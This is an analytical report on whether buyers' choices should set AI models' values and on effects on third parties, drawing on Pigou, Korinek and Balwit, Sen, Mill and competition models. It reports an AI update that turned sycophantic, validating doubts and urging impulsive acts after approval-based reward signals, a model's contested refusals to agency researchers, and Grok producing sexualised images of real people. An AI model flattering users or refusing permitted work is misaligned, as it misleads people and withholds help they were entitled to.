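# Effects on outsiders when buyers' choices select the values of AI models

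## How buyers' choices select the values of AI models

Companies that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make different decisions about what a model will help with, what it will refuse and how it treats questions on which people disagree. Some writers on AI policy hold that competition for customers can settle what values these models should have. People who dislike one model's values can use another, so a developer that wants their business will have to offer values they like. The objection is that a model also affects people who never chose it. For example, a woman who loses her savings to a fraud had no say over which model the fraudster used to write his messages. How much this objection weakens the case for relying on buyers' choices depends on what one expects those choices to achieve, and their defenders have made several different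 claims about that.

In this report, *model values* are the stable dispositions that determine what a model will help with, refuse, emphasise or say when considerations conflict. The term does not imply that the model cares about anything. A *buyer* is any person or firm that chooses a model and can switch to another, including users of a free tier. A *third party* is someone affected by a model who neither chose it nor agreed to that effect.

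### What model values look like

Refusal is the easiest disposition to see. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the US Department of Defense's decision to exclude Anthropic's model Claude from its supply chain. The evidence included Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department feared that a refusal during an active operation could lead to deaths. Anthropic later resolved the refusals at the agency, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), but the court still counted them as evidence. Another customer might choose Claude because of its disposition to refuse.

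A model also has to respond somehow when its user is mistaken, upset or about to act rashly. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT‑4o that tried too hard to please users, a disposition usually called sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

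On a contested political question, a model can argue one side or set out both. *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes another option, in which the user picks a progressive or a conservative perspective from a menu before getting an answer. It also predicts that flat refusal to engage would be unpopular. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, a small change to the prompt moved many models to a more neutral stance that more users trusted. This suggests that even-handed models could sell, although the study measured trust rather than purchases.

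### How purchases act on them

The simplest way for buyers to act on their objections to a model's values is to stop paying for it. At the end of February 2026, Anthropic lost its contract with the Department of Defense after refusing to allow the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own contract with the department. Users posted screenshots of cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions and switches to Claude's paid plan, according to eWeek's *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in US App Store Amid Pentagon AI Dispute*. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States, and 9to5Mac relayed a reported 295% rise in ChatGPT uninstalls.

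Values only partly explain Claude's rise in Apple's store. Claude ranked 42nd until Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's move to put ads in ChatGPT, and Fortune (2026) found it in the top ten from then on. 9to5Mac reports that it held first place only briefly. These users also objected to a contract, not to anything ChatGPT had told them. The episode shows that some buyers will leave over a developer's principles, but it gives little evidence of how many would notice a change in a model's answers, or leave because of it.

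Large customers can bargain over values before they sign. The department's 2025 contracts with Anthropic and three other developers were worth up to $200 million each, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that its exclusion has cost it billions in lost business. Sums like these give a developer a reason to relax a refusal. Besides taking its business elsewhere, the department used a power that ordinary customers don't have and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also restricts what the department's contractors may use. A California court struck down one such designation in August 2026. The one that the Washington court upheld remains in force, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

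Some developers advertise their models' values to attract buyers. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that the leading models lean left and that Llama 4's tilt was "comparable to Grok", the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, according to The New Republic. Conservative social media companies have built their own chatbots, including Gab AI and Truth Search, according to Brookings. Brookings also cites a federal order that ties government purchases of AI models to "ideological neutrality".

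Free users have no payment to withhold, but their attention earns money when a chatbot shows advertisements, and their reactions provide data. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they use the model.

Users' approval can also affect training directly. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and tunes it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI chooses and how much weight it gives each one. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes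 that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had held sycophancy in check. The new model did well in standard tests and users in the trial liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions and began to withdraw it within days. Since the company did not isolate the effect of the buttons, we cannot conclude that approval data alone made the model sycophantic. But the case shows how users can change what a model tends to say without cancelling their subscriptions.

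OpenAI promised more personalisation in its first response to the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so that users could control how ChatGPT behaves. This customisation lets buyers change a model's values, within limits set by the developer, without switching to another model. It also lets one company serve people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) includes this possibility in its model of the market.

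### Hutt and consumer sovereignty

The idea that buyers ought to have this power is much older than AI. The economist William Harold Hutt named it "consumers' sovereignty" in the 1930s. Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty* quotes his 1936 definition. By that definition, a consumer is sovereign when he has not handed over to political institutions, "for authoritarian use", the power that he can exercise socially through "his power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)". Everyone who can buy or decline to buy therefore has some of this power, and people lose their sovereignty when they let the state use it for them by compulsion.

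Hutt was drawing on a familiar comparison between markets and elections. The American economist Frank Fetter had written in 1905 that the market is a democracy in which "every penny gives a right of vote". But some buyers have far more money to spend than others, so a defence ministry with a $200 million contract has more influence than a student on a free tier.

Hutt based his defence of consumer choice on the supreme importance of liberty, and did not argue that consumers choose well. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, likewise found that Hutt gave only passing attention to consumers' welfare or to efficiency, and was concerned with who should hold power in a free society. Hutt's defence also required equality of opportunity and a state strong enough to enforce competition.

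Hutt saw that people's demands restrict one another, since what one person claims is no longer available to others. He thought rational citizens should accept this because anyone who wants to make claims on others must put up with theirs, and because market forces constrain everyone impersonally. This reasoning applies to people who take part in the exchange, but it gives a fraud victim no reason to accept the harm another person's purchase did to her.

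### The prediction

An encyclopedia entry, *Consumer Sovereignty*, distinguishes a descriptive use of the term (markets respond to what consumers want) from a normative one. In the debate about AI, the normative use needs dividing again, because a result can be good for people even if nobody had the right to impose it, and someone can have the right to impose a result that is bad for people. This gives three claims: buyers will shape the values of AI models, the result will serve people well, and developers are entitled to set those values because buyers can leave. Writers often move between these claims without distinguishing them.

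Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, has defended the prediction. He argues that companies usually give customers what they want, and that those that don't tend to lose to companies that do. He sees no strong reason why this should stop. He expects AI systems to become more general and more capable by degrees, without a "first AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system of broadly human ability or better) in any meaningful sense. He accepts that markets and regulation settle how limited systems such as GPT‑4 behave, but rejects the view, which he attributes to many people who worry about advanced AI, that the makers' intentions will settle nearly everything once somebody builds AGI.

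Barnett names regulation alongside market forces throughout, and gives developers' own values a relatively minor role. This limits how well his argument supports relying on markets alone, because if models turn out to behave decently, regulation may be part of the reason. He also assumes that developers can solve the technical problem of giving a model the values they intend. He concedes that a few firms may dominate because training a leading model is so expensive, that a government might take over the industry, and that developers could become rich enough to hold disproportionate political power. Any of these would reduce buyers' influence.

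Several participants at a Hoover Institution conference also foresaw a marketplace where consumers would choose among models with different political values. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) goes further by presenting a mathematical model in which competition among providers whose aims differ in the right way gives a single user the benefits of a perfectly aligned model. Predicting such a marketplace does not by itself imply that the outcome would be good for users or anyone else. Barnett had argued earlier that aligning an AI with human values should not be confused with moral achievement.

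### The welfare claim and the authority claim

Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, makes further claims in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He starts from Friedrich Hayek's point that no planner can know what particular people want, because that knowledge is scattered, often unspoken, and revealed only by their choices. A central body that picked values for everyone's AI would therefore lack the knowledge it needed. Krier would rather give each person an agent, an AI system that acts on their behalf and is tuned to their preferences. He expects competing agents to gain customers if they serve their users and to lose them quickly if they exploit them, because switching will be very easy and people will have much less reason to use what everyone else uses than they do with social media. He suggests vouchers for people whom the market would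 leave out.

The claim about switching most needs scrutiny. An agent that has spent years learning someone's preferences is harder to leave than a search engine, unless the user can move the resulting profile to another agent. Krier says users should have complete control of that profile, but a market will not necessarily give them that control.

R Street Institute's *The Problem With Telling AI What to Think* responds to a lawsuit that xAI filed in April 2026 against a Colorado law requiring developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. R Street argues that developers should make their own editorial choices and users should decide which models serve them. It sees the spread of competing models with distinct approaches to contested topics as evidence that the market already supplies the diversity regulators say they want. It also argues that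 if a model's bias alienates users, competition will correct it more efficiently than a mandate would. That may be true of bias that alienates users, but competition would not correct a slant they enjoy. The thumbs-up data at OpenAI was misleading for a similar reason.

Both pieces also make the authority claim. Krier pictures the rules on an agent as nested dolls, with the law outermost, the provider's policies inside it and the user's preferences at the core. The law forbids an agent to help with fraud, murder or a bioweapon. Within that limit, a provider may refuse anything it thinks would harm its brand or community, because it is "a voluntary association with its own rules" and not a government. A user who finds the rules too strict is "not a captive" and can go to a competitor. On this view the developer needs no vote or mandate, since nobody has to live under its values without agreeing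 to them.

A different argument for developers' authority is often made alongside this one. Inserra (2026), in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, compares a developer's choices about its model to those of a newspaper's editorial board, which the US Constitution protects as speech. A newspaper would keep that right even if its readers had no alternative, so Inserra's argument does not depend on buyers being able to switch developers. But it is an argument against state interference, and a right to publish does not make a publisher answerable to the people it affects. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue instead that democratically accountable public actors should make the value-laden decisions in AI, and that relying heavily on industry leaves those decisions in private hands.

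### What each claim needs

The claims rest on different premises, and a failure that sinks one may leave another afloat.

| Claim | Premises |
|---|---|
| Prediction: buyers will shape model values | Buyers can tell models apart by their values. Enough of them care to act on it. Rival models with other values exist, or customisation can supply them. Developers need the buyers' custom. |
| Welfare claim: the result will serve people well | The prediction holds. Buyers can judge what is good for them, and their purchases and ratings express that judgement. **Those who choose bear the consequences.** |
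| Authority claim: developers may set values because buyers can leave | Buyers know roughly what they are accepting. They can leave at a bearable cost. Staying counts as consent. **Those who choose bear the consequences.** |

The objection about third parties casts doubt on the premise in bold. The prediction doesn't depend on that premise, since buyers may shape a model's values even when other people live with the results. The welfare claim does depend on it, because buyers' satisfaction measures only how a model affects buyers. If much of the harm or benefit falls on other people (economists call such effects externalities), a market full of satisfied customers may still serve people badly. The authority claim has a problem with consent, because "You can always leave" is a fair reply to a customer who dislikes a model's refusals, but not to someone harmed through a model that a stranger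 chose.

Krier's essay opens with externalities, and his outermost doll exists to stop agents from helping with crimes against other people. He also thinks that agents could bargain over many of the lesser harms on their users' behalf. The existence of third parties therefore does not refute his position, which depends on how many of the effects on them the law or a bargain can address.

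## Which effects on outsiders count as externalities

People who use a chatbot affect others in many small ways. A student who gets help with an essay may push a classmate down the ranking, and a man who asks for jokes about priests may upset a devout neighbour who hears him laughing. If every such effect counted against letting buyers choose models' values, the same objection would apply to books, films and most other products. The objection therefore needs a narrower class of effects, which economics partly defines.

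### Pigou's definition

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou considered a seller who helps or harms other people while providing a service to a paying customer. He was interested in cases where the seller cannot charge those who benefit, or those who are harmed cannot get compensation. For example, a householder who puts a lamp at his front door also lights the street for passers-by, who pay nothing, and a landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the farm next door. Both effects are externalities. An arrangement *internalises* an externality if it makes the people who cause it bear the harm or receive the benefit, so that they have a reason to take it into account.

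Pigou's treatment of alcohol comes closest to the case of AI. Following a remark of Bernard Shaw's, he argued that anyone calculating the drink trade's contribution to society should subtract the cost of the extra police and prisons it makes necessary. Some of the brewer's customers, not the brewer himself, commit assaults after he has sold them the beer, and the price of the beer doesn't include the cost of locking them up.

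Because of the condition about payment, the same harm can be an externality in one case and not in another. Pigou notes that the rabbits stop being an uncharged harm if the two neighbours are landlord and tenant, because the rent will adjust to make up for the damage. To find the externalities of AI, we therefore need to know both what harms it does and which of them existing laws and contracts already make people pay for.

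In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) adapt the idea to AI. They say an AI system creates an externality whenever it affects others without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. Their examples include systems that spy on people, trick consumers into buying things, or discriminate unfairly among applicants for jobs or loans. They also mention benefits, such as a tool for scientific discovery that is worth far more to society than to its developer.

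Korinek and Balwit use the definition to separate two things that people may mean when they call an AI system "aligned". A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever this does to others. It has *social alignment* if its goals take account of the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example, a man called Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network, and it turns out to increase political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, he has a problem of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal and got something he didn't want. If he finds out and carries on regardless, the polarisation is the same, but the system is doing what he wants and the failure is one of social alignment.

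Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, runs and controls a system, and they acknowledge that these could be different parties. With a chatbot, usually a developer trains the model and a separate buyer uses it. When buyers abandon models that serve them badly, they push developers towards direct alignment with buyers. A model that writes exactly the messages a fraudster asked for is directly aligned with the fraudster. Competition gives developers no similar reason to provide social alignment, except to the extent that buyers care about other people.

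### What buyers leave out

Buyers can prefer a model that is worse overall once its effects on outsiders are counted. Suppose two models sell at the same price and cost the same to run. Model A is worth $30 a month to its buyer and model B is worth $27, perhaps because B refuses some requests that A would accept. Each month of A's use also costs outsiders $10. Models C and D also match in price and running cost, but only D warns its user when a claim they are about to post online is false. Users find the warnings tiresome, so C is worth $30 a month to them and D is worth $27. The people who would otherwise have believed the false claims gain $10 a month from D.

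| Model | Worth to buyer | Effect on outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 | −$10 | $20 |
| B | $27 | 0 | $27 |
| C | $30 | 0 | $30 |
| D | $27 | +$10 | $37 |

Every buyer who compares A with B chooses A, because it is worth $3 a month more to him. Both have the same price, so his choice doesn't change what he pays or what the developer receives. Each choice of A gains the buyer $3 but costs outsiders $10, reducing total value by $7 a month. With a million buyers, the loss is $7 million a month, even though each buyer is satisfied and has chosen correctly for himself.

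Stronger competition would not remove the loss. If a developer replaced A with B out of concern for outsiders, its customers could switch to a rival that still offered something like A. The loss would disappear only if buyers considered the $10 when choosing, or if a tax or other arrangement made them or the developer pay it.

A model that harms outsiders can still be the better choice. In the example, if A cost outsiders only $2, its total would be $28, and it would be better than the alternative. Buyers make the worse choice here when the external cost exceeds their own advantage of $3. Korinek and Balwit likewise say that the aim is to take externalities properly into account, and that reducing them all to zero is not generally desirable.

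C and D show the same problem when the effect on outsiders is a benefit. Buyers choose C, and each choice again loses $7, this time because readers miss a gain. The market will also produce too little of what makes D valuable. Suppose a developer could spend another $2 a month per user on better warnings, which would be worth an extra $5 to readers but nothing to users. The improvement would be worth making, but the developer couldn't recover the $2, because the readers are not its customers. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important case of this kind. He saw patents as a partial remedy, since they let inventors collect some of the value that would otherwise go to the public.

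Someone could instead say that B confers a benefit of $10 by sparing outsiders a harm. The gap between the totals would still be $7, so the arithmetic doesn't show which description is right. But the choice of description affects who we think should pay. If B confers a benefit, outsiders might reasonably contribute to its cost, whereas few people would say that a fraud victim should pay the fraudster to use a more scrupulous model.

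Adding up dollars also ignores who gains and who loses, as Korinek and Balwit point out about measures of this kind. They contrast such measures with a standard named after the philosopher John Rawls, which ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. If the $10 comes out of a poor pensioner's savings and the extra $3 goes to a prosperous firm, many people would think the choice is worse than a loss of $7 suggests.

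### Separating a model's values from AI in general

Some effects of AI on outsiders have little to do with model values. For example, the electricity a data centre uses does not depend on whether the model running there leans left. An objection to letting buyers select values should concern effects that different values would change. We can therefore ask whether an effect would still occur if the model had different values but the same capabilities, cost and users. For some effects, we should imagine changing the values of every model the user could turn to, since a fraudster refused by one model may try another.

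Surveillance passes this test because a model can refuse to help with it. Unfair discrimination also passes, at least where a model with a different disposition would judge applicants differently. Worker displacement is harder to classify.

Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document and would turn to other work if she could get no more than $60 for it. An AI service offers to do the job for $50, so the client switches and saves $50. The translator loses $40, the difference between her old fee and the least she would have accepted. If she had no other work to turn to, she could keep the client by matching the $50 price, and she would lose $50 while the client gained $50. In both cases, the client gains at least as much as the translator loses.

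Pigou called it a fallacy to count the losses of people who own old machinery as part of the social cost of a new method, because what they lose through lower prices their customers gain. Economists call effects that reach people through market prices *pecuniary externalities*. Pigou's reasoning shows that the total need not fall, but a translator who loses work is still worse off. Korinek and Balwit list such losses among the externalities of AI. They are concerned that systems which displace workers without generating enough new jobs will reduce wages across the economy and increase inequality. This is compatible with Pigou's argument, because a total can rise while many people's share of it shrinks. They also accept that a system which creates a great deal of value may well be worth having even if it displaces some jobs.

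The translator's loss hardly depends on the model's values, however we count it. She loses the client whether the model is even-handed or partisan, strict or lax about fraud. Only a model that refused all translation work would have saved her job. Pigou discussed a similar case, in which British towns put off building electric lighting until their gas plants had worn out. He thought they set a bad example, and argued that holding back a better method also delays the discovery of further improvements. Displacement may be a good reason for retraining or redistribution, but it is little reason to take the choice of model values away from buyers.

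### People who use a model that someone else bought

Many people talk to a chatbot that a firm chose for them. Suppose a tenant reports a broken boiler to her landlord's chatbot. One model might tell her that the landlord has a legal duty to repair it, while another might encourage her to wait. The effect on her clearly depends on the model's values, and the landlord is the buyer. It is less clear whether she is a third party, because she has an agreement with the landlord, though not with the developer.

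Whether an effect on an outsider counts as an externality depends largely on whether she can take her business elsewhere and knows enough to do so. A hotel guest who dislikes the hotel's chatbot can book another hotel next time, and the lost business gives the hotel a reason to choose a better model. A tenant halfway through a lease has much less power over her landlord. A job applicant has even less power over an employer if she never finds out that a model rejected her.

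Korinek and Balwit describe a developer, Ted, who wants his system for screening applicants to be free of racial bias and so leaves race out of the training data. The system learns to use names, addresses and colleges instead, and its decisions are still biased. They treat this as a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not want the bias. But an employer who didn't care about bias would have no complaint about the same system, and the rejected applicants can't refuse to buy it because they aren't its customers. These applicants are fully third parties. The hotel guest is closer to a buyer, and the tenant falls somewhere in between.

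### Disapproval

A man might abhor the values of a model that his neighbour uses, perhaps because it treats his religion as a superstition. He never sees its answers, but it distresses him that people consult it. He did not agree to this, nobody compensates him, and his distress would vanish if the model had other values. The distress therefore seems to satisfy Korinek and Balwit's definition and to pass the test.

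Pigou's definition, at its widest, doesn't exclude such feelings either. He noticed that a motorist who must always have the latest car loses his pleasure in the one he owns when a better model appears. Pigou was willing to count this loss for some purposes, although he expected such reactions to be very slight in the case he cared about, gas lighting.

If disapproval counted as an externality, buyers would in effect need other people's permission to choose a model. Suppose that neither A nor B harms anyone in any other way, but a thousand people dislike A's values, and each would pay one cent a month to stop a particular buyer from using it. Their disapproval adds up to $10 a month, so the buyer ought to switch to B, just as if A had helped to defraud someone of that amount. But other people will dislike B's values. In a country of many millions, it would be easy to find a thousand people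 who dislike almost any set of values enough to pay a cent a month to stop the buyer from using a model that has them. He would get the model he wanted only when too few people minded.

Giving disapproval less weight than other harms would not help, because larger numbers of people could make up for the discount. If we counted it at a tenth of its strength, the disapproval of ten thousand people would weigh as much as that of a thousand did before. The law professor Howard Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, gives this reason for excluding such preferences entirely. The philosopher R. M. Hare had defended utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total satisfaction, by saying that in real life people's hatreds are never intense enough to outweigh the suffering of those they hate. Chang replies that a large enough majority would outweigh a small enough minority even if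 its hatreds were not especially intense.

A related difficulty arises even without adding anything up. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) assumes that some matters should be up to the individual. For example, you should be free to sleep on your belly even if most people are "nosey enough to feel that you must sleep on your back". Sen shows that even a very weak form of this freedom can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that one outcome is better for society than another if everyone prefers it.

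His example has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude does not want to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more. Each has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book.

1. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it. This is his decision, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
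2. Prude would rather have nobody read it than read it himself. This is his decision, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads".
3. Both of them prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

The ranking is circular, so every outcome has another ranked above it. In Sen's proof, this happens only when people care more about what someone else reads than about what they read themselves. But a rule that gives weight to whatever people want can't exclude such people. The same problem could arise with a chatbot that has irreverent values instead of a book.

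Sen concluded that we should sometimes set the Pareto principle aside. Robert Nozick thought that rights should come first and that society should choose only among the outcomes that remain. Allan Gibbard instead allowed people to trade their rights, so that Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to. Sen objected that Lewd might have no way to ensure that Prude kept his side of the bargain. Chang answers that this is a practical problem and doesn't affect whether the trade would be good.

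On Gibbard's view, the man who abhors his neighbour's chatbot may offer the neighbour money to switch, and the neighbour may refuse. His disapproval has some influence, but it can't override the neighbour's choice. This seems a fair way to treat disapproval, but it would be an outrageous way to treat fraud, because the victim would have to offer the person who wanted to defraud her more than the fraud was worth to them. So we still need a reason to give fraud victims a protection that we deny to people who merely disapprove.

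The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, as Chang explains, distinguished *personal* preferences, which concern what someone gets for himself, from *external* preferences, which concern what other people get. In his example, a white applicant to a law school might favour excluding black students because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises them, which is an external one. Dworkin argued that a utilitarian should count only personal preferences. If external preferences also count, a person's prospects depend partly on how much other people respect him or his way of life, which Dworkin called a form of double counting.

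The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed, suggesting that it would be *undercounting* to ignore things that people really do want. Chang accepts that Dworkin's phrase assumes what it needs to prove, and he looks for better grounds. He takes one argument from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that goodwill towards one person can never oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. That argument doesn't apply to the man who abhors the chatbot if he bears nobody ill will and sincerely believes that it corrupts people. Chang answers that such a man may live by his moral views as strictly as he likes, but that imposing them on others against their will fails to treat those others with equal concern and respect.

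Chang accepts some preferences that come from moral beliefs. He thinks people's moral reasons for not wanting to encounter pornography can justify limits on displaying it in public, because the preference is about their own experience. A parent who objects on moral grounds to the chatbot her child's school has chosen is in a similar position, because her objection concerns what happens to her family. We also lose nothing by leaving out a bystander's distress about fraud, since we still count the victim's own loss.

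Chang notes in a footnote that the distinction is weak because Dworkin never specified what counts as a "good". If living in a community that shares my faith is a good for me, then my wish that my neighbours use a pious chatbot becomes a personal preference, and it counts after all. To exclude it, Dworkin needs a narrower idea of what can properly belong to a person's own share of goods, which means he needs an account of which effects on people are harms.

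John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use power over people against their will only "to prevent harm to others", and that their own good is not a sufficient reason. Once someone's conduct damages the interests of others, society has jurisdiction over it, and whether interfering would promote the general welfare becomes "open to discussion". So harm entitles society to consider a restriction, but doesn't settle whether the restriction is a good idea. For example, if a model cost outsiders $2 but was worth $3 more to its buyer than the alternative, society would have jurisdiction but might sensibly leave the model alone.

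Mill thought people need not hide their disapproval. In the chapter *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*, he wrote that someone's low tastes may make him a proper object of distaste, or even of contempt in extreme cases, but that this "cannot justify doing harm to the person". The devout man may therefore think less of his neighbour and tell him so, but he has no claim to have the model changed.

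A critic could reply that Mill's appeal to "interests" doesn't solve the problem, since the devout man will say he has an interest in living among believers. I don't think economics can answer this objection. It takes a moral judgement to say that losing your savings damages your interests but knowing about your neighbour's chatbot does not. Most liberals would readily make that judgement. Defenders of buyer choice need it as much as their critics do, because anyone who counts disapproval as harm has no reason to leave buyers free to choose model values or much else.

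### Persuasion

Mill's account also helps with cases where an outsider is persuaded. Suppose a woman asks a model to help her argue for rent control, and a man who reads her post finds the argument convincing. A model that refused to take sides might not have written the argument, so the effect on him depends on the model's values. He did not agree to this effect in advance, and it might count as an externality on a literal reading of Korinek and Balwit's definition.

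But she does not seem to have harmed him, since he could check her reasons and reject them. Mill left people free to do things that need not affect others "unless they like", provided that the others are adults of ordinary understanding, and this seems to cover a reader who weighs an argument and accepts it. If the argument is sound, he benefits without paying, like the passer-by under Pigou's lamp. The landlords' association has lost a supporter, but it has no more claim to him than a firm has to customers who prefer a competitor. Korinek and Balwit likewise say that society accepts the losses firms cause one another as long as competition is lawful and benefits consumers.

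It would be different if the model had invented the evidence. The reader would then have changed his mind because of a false claim he could not easily check, and his position would be much like that of the consumers in Korinek and Balwit's example who bought goods on false pretexts. Even an honest argument may affect people who never read it, because a reader who accepts it can vote for rent control, and the resulting law will apply to every landlord and tenant in the city.

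## Whether buyers take effects on other people into account

So far the objection has assumed that a buyer compares models only by what they are worth to him, like the one who chose model A over model B even though that choice cost other people $10 a month. But real buyers sometimes care about more than that. Some people pay extra for eggs from hens that live outdoors, and some refuse to buy from a company whose conduct they object to. If buyers of AI models cared enough about outsiders, then to win customers developers would have to avoid harming outsiders, and much of the objection would disappear.

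### What competition can guarantee

A theorem in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* gives the most exact statement of what competition does for users. In it, a user called Alice must choose an action without knowing all the relevant facts. Several companies offer models that could inform her, and each company has its own aims for what she does. Each company first commits to how its model will converse, much as a developer releases a model it has already trained. In one version, Alice evaluates all the models and then uses only the one that serves her best.

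The theorem applies if Alice's aims lie close to the *convex hull* of the companies' aims, which is the set of all their weighted averages, such as 40% of one company's aims and 60% of another's. This condition can hold even if no single company's aims are close to Alice's. In the paper's example, a doctor consults models that drug companies have made or sponsored. Each company wants patients to recover, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. A sale for one company is a lost sale for another, so the commercial aims cancel out in the average, leaving the patients' recovery, which is what the doctor wants.

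Write u for Alice's utility, U₁ to Uₖ for the companies' utilities, and ε for the largest permitted gap between hers and the mixture. The condition is that for some weights p₁ to pₖ, none of them negative and together equal to 1, and some constant c,

|p₁U₁ + … + pₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

whatever Alice does and whatever the facts turn out to be. The theorem then guarantees that she does nearly as well as she would with a single model that shared her aims perfectly. She falls short by at most 2ε, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no company could get more of what it wants by changing its own model while the others kept theirs.

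The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Alice does worse than the theorem guarantees. Any company could then win her over by offering the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer. In an equilibrium no company gains by doing this, so each company must like the present outcome at least as much as the one Alice would get from the aligned model. The present outcome therefore scores at least as high on any weighted average of the companies' aims. But one such average is almost the same as Alice's own aims, so the present outcome can't be much worse for her, which contradicts the supposition. The gap ε between that average and her aims counts twice because the argument compares two outcomes.

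The paper also tests whether people's aims are likely to lie near the hull. In one test, a language model wrote 100 variants of the same instructions, each an imperfect attempt to capture somebody's values. The best weighted average of the variants had about 52% less error than the best single variant for moral judgements, and about 71% less for film ratings. This supports the condition, though only in simple cases. The theorem also assumes that Alice makes the best possible use of the models and that the companies reach equilibrium in a very complicated game. The paper describes both as strong assumptions.

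Even if we grant all of them, the guarantee covers only Alice. Her utility depends on what she does and on the facts, so a stranger's loss affects it only if she cares about the stranger. The doctor's patients did not choose the model, but they do well because the doctor wants them to recover. People she doesn't care about may do worse. Suppose an antibiotic would clear up one patient's mild infection a little sooner but would also help resistant bacteria to spread. If the doctor thinks only of that patient, the model would give her excellent help in prescribing it.

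The hull could give outsiders some protection if the companies cared about them. Suppose every company puts some weight on the losses of fraud victims. Then every average of the companies' aims also puts some weight on those losses, so a fraudster who puts none on them is outside the hull, and the theorem guarantees him little. But if even one company puts no weight on them, the hull may extend far enough to include him. New companies with different aims make the theorem's condition easier to satisfy, which helps users in general, including the fraudster.

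*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* extends the analysis to many users who want different things. It compares companies that can tailor a model to each user with companies that must offer everyone the same one, as happens when anyone can download a model. If companies can tailor their models and a condition much like the original holds, every user does nearly as well as they would with an aligned model that has only the information all the companies share. Adding a user with unusual preferences doesn't weaken this guarantee for the others. Without tailoring, competition can fail every user. In one of the paper's examples, each of two companies wants to inform one of two users but wants even more to keep the other uninformed. Neither company reveals anything useful, because it would have to tell both users the same thing.

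For those two users this is a failure. But if one of them had been looking for a way to poison someone, the companies' silence would have protected the victim. The analysis leaves out that benefit because it assumes that a user's utility depends only on her own interaction. Tailoring would also guarantee good service to the poisoner if his aims met the condition. In both papers, then, the effects on outsiders depend on how much users or companies happen to care about them.

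### How much a buyer would have to care

We can measure a buyer's concern for outsiders by w, the weight he gives to a dollar they lose compared with a dollar of his own. A buyer with w = 0 ignores outsiders, and one with w = 1 minds their losses as much as his own. Model A is then worth 30 − 10w to the buyer and model B is worth 27, so he switches to B when w is above 0.3. The same threshold applies to models C and D, where the more considerate model costs the buyer $3 and gives readers $10.

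More generally, w must exceed the buyer's own advantage divided by the loss to outsiders. A buyer who gains $3 from A by doing $100 of damage will give it up if w is above 0.03. If the damage is $4, w must be above 0.75, although A is still the worse choice overall. Only a buyer with w = 1 would choose correctly in every case. Concern below the threshold has no effect unless a developer offers something in between. When the damage is $4, a buyer with w = 0.2 chooses A, as does one who doesn't care about outsiders.

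Total harm can fall even if only some buyers care about other people. If 400,000 of the million buyers in the earlier example were above the threshold and switched, the monthly loss would drop from $7 million to $4.2 million. This assumes that every buyer does the same amount of damage with A, but in practice the people who do the most damage are likely to be the ones who care least. A fraudster who takes $1,000 from a pensioner gains about what she loses, so he would need a w of about 1 to stop, and someone who cared that much about her would be unlikely to become a fraudster. Some users want to cause harm, as did those who had Grok make sexualised images of real people. When conscientious users leave a permissive model, it remains available to the others unless the developer restricts it, either on its own initiative or because it has lost so much business.

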